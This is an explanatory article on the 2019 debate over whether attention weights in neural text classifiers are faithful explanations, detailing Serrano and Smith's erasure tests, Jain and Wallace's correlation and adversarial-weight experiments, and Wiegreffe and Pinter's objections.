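# "Is Attention Interpretable?": Serrano and Smith's erasure tests and the debate over attention as explanation

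## How attention weights came to be read as explanations

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that combines many vectors (lists of numbers) into one by taking a weighted sum. In a network that processes text, each vector usually stands for a word or a sentence, and the network computes new weights for every text. Engineers adopted attention because it made their models more accurate. Neural networks are notoriously hard to interpret, and attention also seemed to help with this, because anyone can print the weights next to the words and see which words got the largest ones. By the late 2010s, many researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for human language, were presenting these displays of weights as explanations of their models' decisions.

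In 2019 three papers examined the habit of reading attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against it in *Attention is not Explanation*. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested it in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by removing the items that trained text classifiers attended to. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The models they studied were small by later standards, but the same question arose for the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, because attention is central to it too.

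### The attention layer

Attention originated in machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded each source sentence as a single fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector for each source word and had the network compute a new weighted sum of those vectors for each word of the translation. This raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 on an English-to-French test.

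A text classifier uses attention more simply, often with just one weighted sum over the whole text. First, an encoder turns each word into a vector. In most of the models in this debate, the encoder was a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes the text once from left to right and once from right to left. Each word's vector is therefore a contextualised representation, which also carries information from the words on either side and, in principle, from the entire text.

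A scoring function then gives each vector a single number. In the version that Serrano and Smith tested, the function passes the vector $h_i$ through one small layer and compares the result with a "context vector" $c$, which the model learns in training and then uses for every text. An operation called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$e_i = c^\top \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad s = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

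Here $W$ and $b$ are also learned parameters, $e_i$ is the score of item $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The sum $s$ then goes to the classifier itself, which outputs a probability for each class.

If the words in the three-word review "truly awful film" had scores of 1, 2 and 0, the exponentials of those scores would be 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the encoder's vectors for the three words were (1, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 3), the weighted sum would be about (2.9, 1.6), and the classifier would receive only that pair of numbers. Each extra point of score multiplies an item's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. A few items can therefore easily account for most of the total weight, which makes pictures of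 attention weights look crisp.

Ordinary training adjusts the encoder, the scoring function and the classifier together to predict the correct label. It does not require the attention weights to explain that prediction.

### Heatmaps as reasons

The paper that introduced attention weights also included the first plots of them. Each plot was a grid with English words along one side and French words along the other, with brighter squares for larger weights. For "European Economic Area", the bright squares ran in reverse order because French puts "zone" first. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the plots show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". A bilingual reader can at least check whether a plot like this pairs words with their translations, as it does with "Area" and "zone".

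In text classification, attention weights can't be checked against a dictionary, because the output is one label for the whole text and no dictionary lists the words that a label comes from. Researchers still visualized the weights, now as heatmaps that put a darker colour behind words with higher weight. Jain and Wallace open with a typical example, in which a model reads a hostile film review and gives it a 0.01 probability of being positive. The heatmap highlights "waste" in "what a waste of time", and they remark that it is tempting to conclude that this word is largely responsible for the prediction.

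Serrano and Smith modelled their classifiers on a design from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. It applies attention first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences within the document. Yang and colleagues call the softmax output an "importance weight" and say that one benefit of attention is that it "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Their heatmaps of Yelp restaurant reviews colour words and sentences by weight, and "delicious" and "terrible" are strongly coloured. In one favourable review, the sentence "I don't even like scallops" gets little weight. They comment that the model worked out from the context that the review was positive and "chooses to ignore this sentence".

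The coloured words in an attention map are offered as the reasons for the model's answer, but the colours show only where the weights were high. Yang and colleagues also had evidence beyond individual examples. Across the Yelp test set, the weight on "good" tended to rise with the review's rating, and the weight on "bad" tended to fall. Learned attention also beat a plain average of the vectors on all six of their datasets, by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. So the weights match a human reader's sense of which words matter, and using them improves accuracy a little. Neither finding settles whether the coloured words produced a given decision, because Yang and colleagues did not test what happened when those words were removed.

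Researchers also used attention weights as explanations in medicine. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built a model to make predictions from health records and tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients. They called it "clinically interpretable", arguing that its two levels of attention detect the influential past visits and the significant clinical variables within them. Jain and Wallace cite this model as an example of the practice, along with work on image captioning and knowledge bases. Serrano and Smith's examples include researchers who used attention weights to debug translation systems, and others who used them to pick out the typical features of satirical news or of personal attacks in online arguments.

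A footnote in Jain and Wallace's paper admits that Wallace had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability, in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016). Human annotators had marked the sentences that supported each document's label. The model learned to estimate the probability that a sentence was one of these, and multiplied the sentence's vector by that estimate before adding the vectors up. Zhang and colleagues described this as a supervised form of attention, although the weights need not add up to 1 as standard attention weights do. They wrote that the model "naturally provides explanations for its predictions", since the sentences with the highest estimates are "by construction" the ones it relied on most. Sarah Wiegreffe, who took the other side in the later dispute, had helped design a 2018 system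 for assigning medical codes to clinical notes. A revised version of Jain and Wallace's paper adds that system to its list of work that presented attention this way.

Jain and Wallace summarise the common view by quoting Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), who call attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models" in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They leave out the rest of the passage, where Li and colleagues limit the remark to tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarisation, and recommend erasure instead for tasks that attention does not model well. Jain and Wallace also observe that researchers seldom stress interpretability in translation. So the habit of reading attention as explanation had taken hold mostly in classification, which Li and colleagues' remark did not cover.

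People also continued to read attention weights as explanations after the dispute. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the weights as "a direct indication" of what is most important to a model, though it also reports the disagreement and urges great care.

### The claim in dispute

A heatmap doesn't come with a stated interpretation, so anyone who wants to test one must first choose an interpretation. Serrano and Smith treat attention weights as a ranking of importance, in which item $i$ mattered more to the model's output than item $j$ if it received more attention. This reading concerns only order, so a weight of 0.6 need not mean twice the importance of a weight of 0.3. People who look at heatmaps probably infer more than that, for instance that the two or three darkest words would have been enough for the decision. But if even the order is wrong,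 these stronger readings have little support.

The meaning of the claim also depends on what counts as an "item". A heatmap colours words, but each weight applies to the vector that the encoder produced at a word's position. If a review contains the phrase "not good", a bidirectional encoder may well include the negation in the vector at "good". A large weight on that vector could accurately reflect what the classifier used, yet the heatmap would still show "good" as the reason for a bad rating.

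The claim can mean that attention ranks the original words by importance, or that it ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer. Jain and Wallace examine the first version. Serrano and Smith test the second, which they call "the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet", because it ignores what the encoder did beforehand. Meeting this standard would not show that the heatmap is accurate, since the encoder might have moved information from one position to another. Failing it would be stronger evidence against the heatmap, because it is hard to see how weights that misrank the vectors they multiply could rank the underlying words correctly, except by luck. The two versions are equivalent only when each word's vector depends on that word alone, and both teams trained some models of that kind for comparison.

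### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model produced its output. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two, and they give an example of the harm this could cause. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst kind, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the prediction.

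Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, because one can ask people whether an explanation seems convincing. People cannot judge faithfulness in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether people work better with the explanations does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that look sensible and would make better decisions, even though the system picks the highlighted words arbitrarily.

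Serrano and Smith also count a model as interpretable when it gives a wrong answer, as long as the explanation correctly identifies the factors behind that answer. Explanations are especially useful for understanding mistakes. Li and colleagues, for example, looked for words whose removal would most improve a sentiment model's prediction. One was "bonehead", in a very favourable line about "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". A test that rewarded agreement with human reasons would penalise an explanation that highlighted "bonehead", because people wouldn't give that word as a reason to call the review positive. But the explanation would show a developer which word was pushing the model in the wrong direction.

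Faithfulness alone does not make a good explanation. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, point out that the most faithful account of a network would be the network itself, which no one can read, so an explanation has to leave things out. Some researchers cited by Wiegreffe and Pinter use "explanation" more loosely, to mean a plausible reconstruction after the fact, much like the stories people tell to justify their past actions. Jain and Wallace's revised paper says explicitly that its subject is faithful explanation, meaning whether attention weights indicate why a model made its prediction.

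### The measures and the order of the papers

The three papers use two measures of the distance between probability distributions to compare predictions or sets of attention weights. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so a classifier whose output moves from 90/10 to 70/30 has moved by 0.2. Jensen-Shannon divergence averages how far each of two distributions lies from their midpoint. Its scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Swapping the two largest weights in "truly awful film" gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.10. Jain and Wallace, and later Wiegreffe and Pinter, apply total variation distance to predictions and Jensen-Shannon divergence to attention weights. Serrano and Smith apply Jensen-Shannon divergence to predictions, so their figures are not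 directly comparable with those in the other two papers.

The papers appeared at three computational linguistics conferences within six months. At NAACL in Minneapolis in June 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that standard attention layers do not provide meaningful explanations and should not be treated as though they do. Serrano and Smith, working independently, followed at ACL in Florence in July. They argued that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance and do not justify a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter had meanwhile published their first objections to Jain and Wallace in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace had revised their paper after the online discussion that followed. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full reply, presented at EMNLP in November, responds to the revised version. It argues that Jain and Wallace have not disproved the usefulness of attention as explanation, and that this usefulness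 depends on what "explanation" means.

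## Serrano and Smith's erasure tests

Serrano and Smith tested the narrower claim that attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer. If the ranking is right, erasing the vectors with the largest weights should change the output most.

### The procedure

Each test begins with an ordinary run of the model on a text, which gives the original class probabilities, $p$. The experimenter then sets the attention weights of the chosen items to zero in the model's final attention layer and renormalises the rest, which means dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. If $E$ is the set of erased items, every other item $i$ gets the new weight

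$$\alpha'_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j \notin E} \alpha_j}$$

The classifier runs again on the new weighted sum and outputs new probabilities, $q$. Serrano and Smith recorded the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$, and whether the top-ranked class changed, which they call a decision flip.

In the "truly awful film" example, the attention weights were 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Erasing "awful" and renormalising raises the weights of "truly" and "film" to 0.73 and 0.27, and the weighted sum moves from (2.9, 1.6) to about (0.7, 0.8). Without renormalisation, the sum would shrink to about (0.2, 0.3). Serrano and Smith wanted to avoid this because a classifier is never trained on such shrunken vectors, so its response to them might not reflect its normal behaviour.

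Erasing "awful" at the attention layer leaves the vectors for "truly" and "film" unchanged, including any trace of "awful" that the encoder had already put into them. If Serrano and Smith had instead deleted the word from the text, the encoder would have computed new vectors for the other words and the attention layer would have computed new weights, so nobody could tell which of these changes had changed the output.

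Renormalising also has a drawback, since it gives the surviving items weights that the model never computed for that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace's experiments degrade the model by detaching attention weights from the parameters that produced them, and that objection also applies here.

### Four datasets and 24 models

In one of the four datasets, Yahoo Answers, the task is to sort questions into ten topics. In the other three, it is to predict a review's rating, with ten possible ratings for films on IMDB and five for Amazon and Yelp. Amazon reviews are the shortest, averaging 73 words and 4.3 sentences, and IMDB reviews are the longest, averaging 395 words and 16.2 sentences.

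Serrano and Smith trained 24 models, six architectures on each of four datasets. Half are hierarchical, like Yang and colleagues' design. The tests concern only the final attention layer, which in these models weights sentences, so the erased items are whole sentences. The other half are flat, with a single attention layer over all the words of the text, so the erased items are words.

Each design has three versions. The first uses a recurrent encoder, which can carry information across the whole sequence. The second uses a convolutional encoder, which mixes each item's vector only with those of its two nearest neighbours on either side. The third has no encoder, so in the flat model each vector depends on only one word.

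Accuracy ranged from 45.4% for the flat model without an encoder on IMDB to 75.5% for the flat recurrent model on Yahoo Answers. The Amazon models were less accurate than Yang and colleagues had reported. The tests do not depend on correct answers, which makes this shortfall less important. Serrano and Smith also saw the same patterns on the datasets where their models matched or approached the original results.

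### Erasing one item

The simplest test compares the item with the highest attention weight with another item picked at random from the same text. Serrano and Smith erased each of them separately and subtracted one effect from the other:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\text{top}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\text{random}})$$

In the vast majority of cases, erasing the item with the highest attention weight changed the output more than erasing a random item. When the random item had the larger effect, the difference was nearly always close to zero, and the two items mostly had similar weights. This is roughly what one would hope to see from a good ranking. The clearest exception was the hierarchical models on Yahoo Answers, where the random sentence more often had the larger effect despite a much smaller weight.

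However, many of the positive differences in effect were close to zero, even when the top item's weight exceeded the other's by 0.4, which would look like a strong contrast on a heatmap. The differences rose clearly only when a single item held most of the weight.

Decision flips show the same thing more concretely. For the recurrent hierarchical models, the percentages of test cases were:

| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Each does | Neither does |
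|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Cases where only the top item's erasure changed the decision outnumbered cases where only the random item's did, by ratios ranging from about three to one on Amazon to nine to one on IMDB. But erasing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 85% of cases on every dataset. Across all 24 models, erasing the top item flipped between 4.5% and 41.4% of decisions. The lowest figure came from the convolutional hierarchical model on Yahoo Answers, where the top sentence was hardly a better guide than a random one. There, only the top sentence's erasure flipped the decision in 3.3% of cases, and only the random sentence's did in 2.1%.

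The flat models look better on this comparison. In the recurrent flat model on IMDB, erasing the word with the highest attention weight flipped the decision in 14.5% of cases where erasing a random word did not. The reverse happened in 0.1% of cases. This is weak evidence for attention because a random word in a text of several hundred words nearly always has a tiny weight, and erasing it changes almost nothing.

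Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy explains many of the unchanged decisions. A question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic, so removing one doesn't change the decision. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising for the hierarchical models, which typically attend over ten or fewer sentences.

Some arithmetic makes the point about redundancy precise. The classifier in these models is linear, so its score for a class on the whole text (before the last softmax) is the weighted average of the scores it would give each item's vector alone. Suppose the whole text has score $S$, and the erased item has weight $\alpha$ and score $s$. Erasing the item and renormalising then changes the text's score by

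$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(S - s)$$

The change from erasing an item depends on its attention weight and on how far its score is from the average. An item with half of all the attention can be erased without effect if the remaining items average to the same score.

### Erasing down a ranking

If several sentences support the same decision, erasing them one at a time will not show how important they are together. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. They reasoned that the top items in a useful ranking should explain the decision concisely, by forming the smallest set whose removal changes it.

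Checking this directly would require trying every subset of each text's items to find the smallest flipping set. A text of 104 words, the average for Yahoo Answers, has about 2 × 10³¹ subsets. Researchers often get around such problems by testing explanations on texts where they know which words must matter. Serrano's doctoral dissertation, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (2024), returns to this study and explains that this was not an option here because the encoder could have moved the crucial information into any of the vectors.

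So Serrano and Smith compared attention with three other rankings. If another ranking often flips the decision after fewer erasures, attention must have missed a smaller flipping set. The first alternative was a random order. The second was a gradient ranking, based on the probability of the model's top class:

$$d(x) = \frac{\exp(\max_i x_i)}{\sum_i \exp x_i}$$

Here $x$ is the list of class scores. The gradient of $d$ with respect to an item's attention weight is how fast this probability rises as the weight increases slightly. The item with the highest gradient ranks first. The third ranking multiplies each item's gradient by its attention weight.

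An invented two-class example shows how these rankings can disagree. Three items have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and class scores of 0.2, 2 and −1. The model picks the first class if the attention-weighted sum of the scores is positive. The sum is 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5, so it picks the first class.

Attention order starts with the first item. Erasing it leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the total rises to 0.8. The total turns negative only after the second item is erased too, so attention order needs two erasures. Gradient order follows the class scores, because a small increase in an item's weight changes the total in proportion to its score. It starts with the second item, and erasing that item alone lowers the total to −0.14. The item with the most attention was close to neutral, and the decision depended on the item with the second-largest weight.

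Multiplying gradient by attention gives 0.1, 0.6 and −0.2, which also ranks the second item first. In a two-class case like this one, erasing items in order of this product always flips the decision in the fewest possible erasures, because the decision depends only on the sign of the sum of the remaining products. With five or ten classes it may take more, since the strongest rival class can change from one erasure to the next.

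In the real models, erasing weights in order of attention often flipped decisions sooner than erasing them in random order, so the weights contain some information about importance. But the gradient ranking usually did better in the 16 models with encoders. In ten of them, it flipped the decision with fewer erasures than the attention ranking in more than half of the test cases. In all 16, cases where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The product ranking often needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient ranking.

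The gap between the rankings remained when Serrano and Smith measured how much of the original attention had been removed by the time the decision flipped, instead of how many items. This check matters because counting items could exaggerate the gap if the rankings differed only among tiny weights, where the difference wouldn't be visible in a heatmap. For most models, the gradient and product rankings typically removed less of the total attention than the attention ranking did, often by around 0.25 or more. They must have placed some lightly weighted items ahead of heavily weighted ones, which flipped the decision sooner.

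The clearest example, in the appendix to the 2019 paper, is the flat convolutional model on Amazon reviews. Erasing the word with the most attention flipped 8.1% of decisions, compared with 17.4% for the word with the highest gradient and 35.4% for the word with the highest product of attention and gradient. So for at least 27% of these reviews, erasing a single word would have flipped the decision, but that word was not the one with the most attention. In all 24 models, erasing the item with the highest product flipped more decisions than erasing the item with the most attention.

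Serrano and Smith write that erasing the gradient's top item flipped fewer decisions than erasing attention's top item in 14 of the 24 models, but their tables show this in only 10, with the gradient ahead in the other 14. On either count, part of the gradient ranking's advantage must come from cases that need several erasures.

In many of the models, changing the decision took a surprisingly large number of erasures under every ranking. The effect was strongest in the recurrent flat models, where attention typically covers hundreds of words and only a few have sizeable weights. The decision often stayed the same even after all the words that a heatmap would have highlighted were erased. Serrano and Smith add that even a perfect ranking would be little help to a reader if its explanation ran to hundreds of words.

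If the decision had still not changed when one item was left, Serrano and Smith erased that item too and gave the classifier a vector of zeros. They excluded cases where even this did not change the decision, along with texts that had only one item. A flip at the last step therefore shows only that the classifier assigns the zero vector to a different class. Such flips may well have been common for the combinations of model and ranking in which the median case needed all or nearly all of its items erased.

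### The effect of the encoder

Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoders caused many of the late flips. Earlier work on translation had found that such encoders can shift information between neighbouring words, so that attention lands one position away from the word it seems to concern. In a classifier, the encoder might spread the evidence from a few informative words over the vectors of many others.

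Spreading of this kind would make it hard for any method to flip the decision. Renormalised attention always gives a weighted average of the remaining vectors. If a linear classifier would assign each of those vectors to the same class on its own, it must also assign every weighted average of them to that class, so no order of erasure can flip the decision before the last item is removed. A late flip may therefore mean that the ranking is poor, or that the evidence is spread across all the items and there is little to rank. Comparing rankings is more informative because they are all tested on the same vectors.

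The results fit this explanation. Among the flat models, decisions flipped after far fewer erasures with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one. The difference was smaller in the hierarchical models, probably because a convolution that includes two neighbours on either side already covers much of a document with only a few sentences. Models with no encoder needed far fewer erasures. In the flat Amazon model without an encoder, between 0.5% and 12.4% of reviews, depending on the ranking, needed more than half of their words erased.

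Attention also compared better with gradients in the models without encoders. Ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, although ranking by the product of the two still often flipped decisions with fewer erasures. In the flat IMDB model without an encoder, erasing the top word by attention flipped 27.9% of decisions, compared with 11.4% for the top word by gradient. Using different methods, Jain and Wallace similarly found that attention weights agreed far more closely with gradients when a simple encoder processed each word separately than when the encoder was recurrent.

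However, quick flips can also mean that a model's decisions are brittle. Random erasure, too, flipped decisions more easily in most of the models without encoders, which Serrano and Smith take as a sign of brittleness. In the hierarchical Amazon model, erasing one random sentence flipped 19.8% of decisions without an encoder, compared with 5.4% with a recurrent one. The models without encoders were also less accurate than the recurrent ones, by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points. A developer who wants more informative attention weights could leave out the encoder, but would lose accuracy.

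The encoder's effect also matters for the stronger claim that a heatmap ranks the original words by importance. The recurrent models kept their decisions through much more erasure than the other models did, so their evidence cannot have stayed at the positions of a few words. Serrano and Smith conclude that the weight on a contextualised representation need not correspond neatly to the word at that position.

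### Scope of the conclusion

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts input components' overall importance to a model" but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They use the gradient and product rankings only to show that smaller flipping sets exist, not as the correct answer that attention failed to match. Neither ranking is guaranteed to find the smallest set. They also acknowledge that attention may be interpretable in some way other than as an importance ranking.

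Serrano and Smith define importance strictly, counting only items that support the model's top-ranked class. In the invented example, the third item counts against the winning class, so erasing it would strengthen the decision. If a model gave this item a large weight, the flip test would count that weight as a mistake, even though the model would be using the item heavily. Attention weights have no sign, so unlike the gradient ranking, they cannot separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it. This gives gradients a built-in advantage in the test. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could instead ask which items push the model towards any class, but they point out that this would be hard to measure without decision flips as a guide.

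Decision flips also suit classification better than other tasks. When a model has only five or ten classes to choose from, a flip is a substantial change. A translation system or language model picks each word from a very large vocabulary, so almost any disturbance might change its choice, and a flip would reveal little about what mattered. Applying the method to such systems would require a different threshold for a meaningful change.

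Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, and only in models where that layer produces a single weighted sum. They did not test multi-head attention, in which transformers run several attention computations in parallel, and they warned that it might behave differently. Five years later, Serrano judged that subsequent work, including studies of transformers, had found "similarly mixed results".

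## Jain and Wallace's case and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Unlike Serrano and Smith, Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights identify the words in the text responsible for a model's output. If the weights do this, they reasoned, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both on seven binary classification datasets, four question-answering tasks and SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Their main results are for models with an LSTM encoder, a common kind of recurrent network.

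### Agreement with other importance measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. One was a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. For the other, leave-one-out, they deleted the word, ran the whole model again and recorded how much the output changed.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If two rankings of $n$ items put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

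$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. In "truly awful film", attention ranks "awful" first, then "truly", then "film". A gradient ranking of "awful", "film", "truly" would agree with attention on the order of two of the three word pairs, so tau would be 0.33.

For negative film reviews from IMDB, the average tau between attention and gradients was 0.44 with the recurrent encoder and 0.67 with a simple "average" encoder, which processes each word separately. The gap was widest for the baseball posts in 20 Newsgroups, where the task is to tell baseball from hockey. There, tau was 0.07 with the recurrent encoder and 0.79 with the simple one. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.44 means that attention and gradients rank 72% of word pairs in the same order, and 0.07 means 54%, when chance would give 50%. These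 figures come from the conference paper. Jain and Wallace's revised version shows the same pattern, with 0.37 and 0.65 for IMDB and 0.08 and 0.65 for 20 Newsgroups.

One weakness of tau is that it gives the more or less arbitrary order of irrelevant words as much weight as the order of important ones, and most words in a long review are irrelevant. Jain and Wallace accept this, but point out that the noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other better than attention did with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson correlation instead, because tiny differences in score can change a ranking, while Pearson compares the scores themselves.

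Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments "convincing" and did not contest them. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) raised a more serious challenge by asking whether any importance measure is good enough to be a standard for judging the others. It compared five newer measures and found an average tau of only 0.27 between them, excluding pairs of closely related methods. The average tau between these measures and attention was 0.17. Rejecting attention for low agreement would therefore seem to require rejecting most of the alternatives too.

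But these averages combine two very different models. In an LSTM model like Jain and Wallace's, the other measures agreed with one another at 0.43 and with attention at 0.18, so attention was indeed the outlier. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, the figures were 0.11 and 0.17. The criticism therefore weakens the correlation test mainly in transformers, and the original result much less. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues reported that Pearson correlation gave similar results, and urged researchers to stop judging attention by rank correlation.

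Neely and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct ranking. If two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, it is not clear which word should rank higher. Jain and Wallace had themselves declined to treat gradients as "ground truth" and admitted that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test their other expectation, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, keeping the encoder's vectors fixed. They recorded the median total variation distance between the new predictions and the original one. This median was small for many texts, even when one word had held most of the attention.

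They then searched for adversarial attention, the weights that differ most from the model's own while leaving its prediction almost unchanged. If $\alpha$ is the original set of weights and $\hat y(\alpha)$ is the resulting prediction, the search looks for the $\tilde\alpha$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JS}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

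The permitted change $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The full version searches for several alternatives at once and rewards differences between them. For many texts the search reached a Jensen-Shannon divergence close to the maximum of 0.69, so the new weights fell almost entirely on different words than the original weights did.

Jain and Wallace open their paper with a negative film review. The model's original attention weights highlight "waste" and the adversarial weights highlight "was", but the predicted probability that the review is positive is 0.01 with either set. Shuffling the review's attention weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

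The invented example from the erasure tests shows how easily this can happen. Its three items have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and class scores of 0.2, 2 and −1, so the weighted total is 0.5. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same total, although the item that had the most attention now has none.

The diabetes dataset was an exception. The model reads a hospital discharge summary and predicts whether it carries the diagnosis code for diabetes. When the answer was yes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the original. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when attention moves away from them.

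### The two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, so they can't be treated as free to vary. People find heatmaps informative because the model learned to attend to the highlighted words, and substituting other weights by hand removes this connection. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any one model would produce all of them. Showing that attention is arbitrary would require a second model that makes the same predictions but attends to different words throughout.

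Their other objection is that attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "boring", and either is enough for a negative prediction. A model that attends to "awful" has still used "awful", even though attending to "boring" would have given the same answer. Alternative weightings are also bound to exist in a binary classifier, because it reduces the text to a single number. The average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 words, and countless weightings of 179 numbers give the same weighted average.

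Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this in their paper, writing that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model's own parameters and that several plausible explanations may exist. In a later blog reply, summarised in a joint 2023 talk with Wiegreffe, Jain agreed that the attention model matters more than the heatmap, but asked why researchers then show heatmaps of a handful of examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention reveals which one the model used.

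The film review is harder to defend than the "awful" and "boring" case, because "was" is not a second reason to call a film bad. The most likely explanation is that the recurrent encoder had put evidence from elsewhere in the review into the vector at "was". The adversarial weights would then be a legitimate way to combine the vectors, but a heatmap of either set of weights would mislead someone who thinks it shows which words mattered.

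### Whether the model needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM models for six of the binary classification datasets. In the simplest, they trained the same model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On AG News, where the task is to separate world news from business news, this model reached an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The gap was also under 0.01 on 20 Newsgroups and on SST, a set of short film-review sentences. It was larger on the diabetes dataset, where the model scored 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned attention.

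Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they kept SST as a borderline case but dropped the two news datasets. Dropping them removes Jain and Wallace's most striking correlation, 0.07 on 20 Newsgroups, but not the weak correlations on IMDB and diabetes, where attention helped more.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, ran the same comparison on more tasks. With the standard attention layer, training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point in single-text classification. It lowered accuracy on SNLI by 41.8 points from 75.7, and reduced the translation score on one dataset by 10.4 BLEU points from 31.3. They argue that attention over a single text acts only as a gate that lets more or less of each vector through, so its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning.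 They consider attention interpretable where the weights also depend on a second text.

The model's design, however, is a simpler explanation for the size of the SNLI drop. The classifier receives only a weighted sum over the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the answer only through the attention weights. Accuracy fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. Neely and colleagues gave their LSTM classifier weighted sums of both sentences, and uniform weights lowered its SNLI accuracy only from 80.7% to 80.4%. Whether a model needs attention depends on its design as well as on the task. Jain and Wallace also did not find better agreement between attention and gradients on SNLI, where tau was between 0.31 and 0.33 for the recurrent encoder.

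A model may also rely on attention even when another model could perform almost as well without it. Vashishth and colleagues found that IMDB accuracy fell by only 0.8 points when they trained with uniform attention weights, but by 6.3 points when they trained normally and imposed uniform weights afterwards. The normally trained model was using its attention weights, so it is still worth asking whether they explain its decisions.

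### Random seeds and frozen weights

Adversarial weights are only impressive if they differ from the original weights by more than chance would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured the chance variation by training the same model with eight random seeds and comparing the resulting attention weights. On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little. On diabetes, the weights for negative cases varied widely between seeds, which makes the adversarial results for those cases less remarkable. This variation also gives users a reason to worry, because the heatmap they see can change with the random seed.

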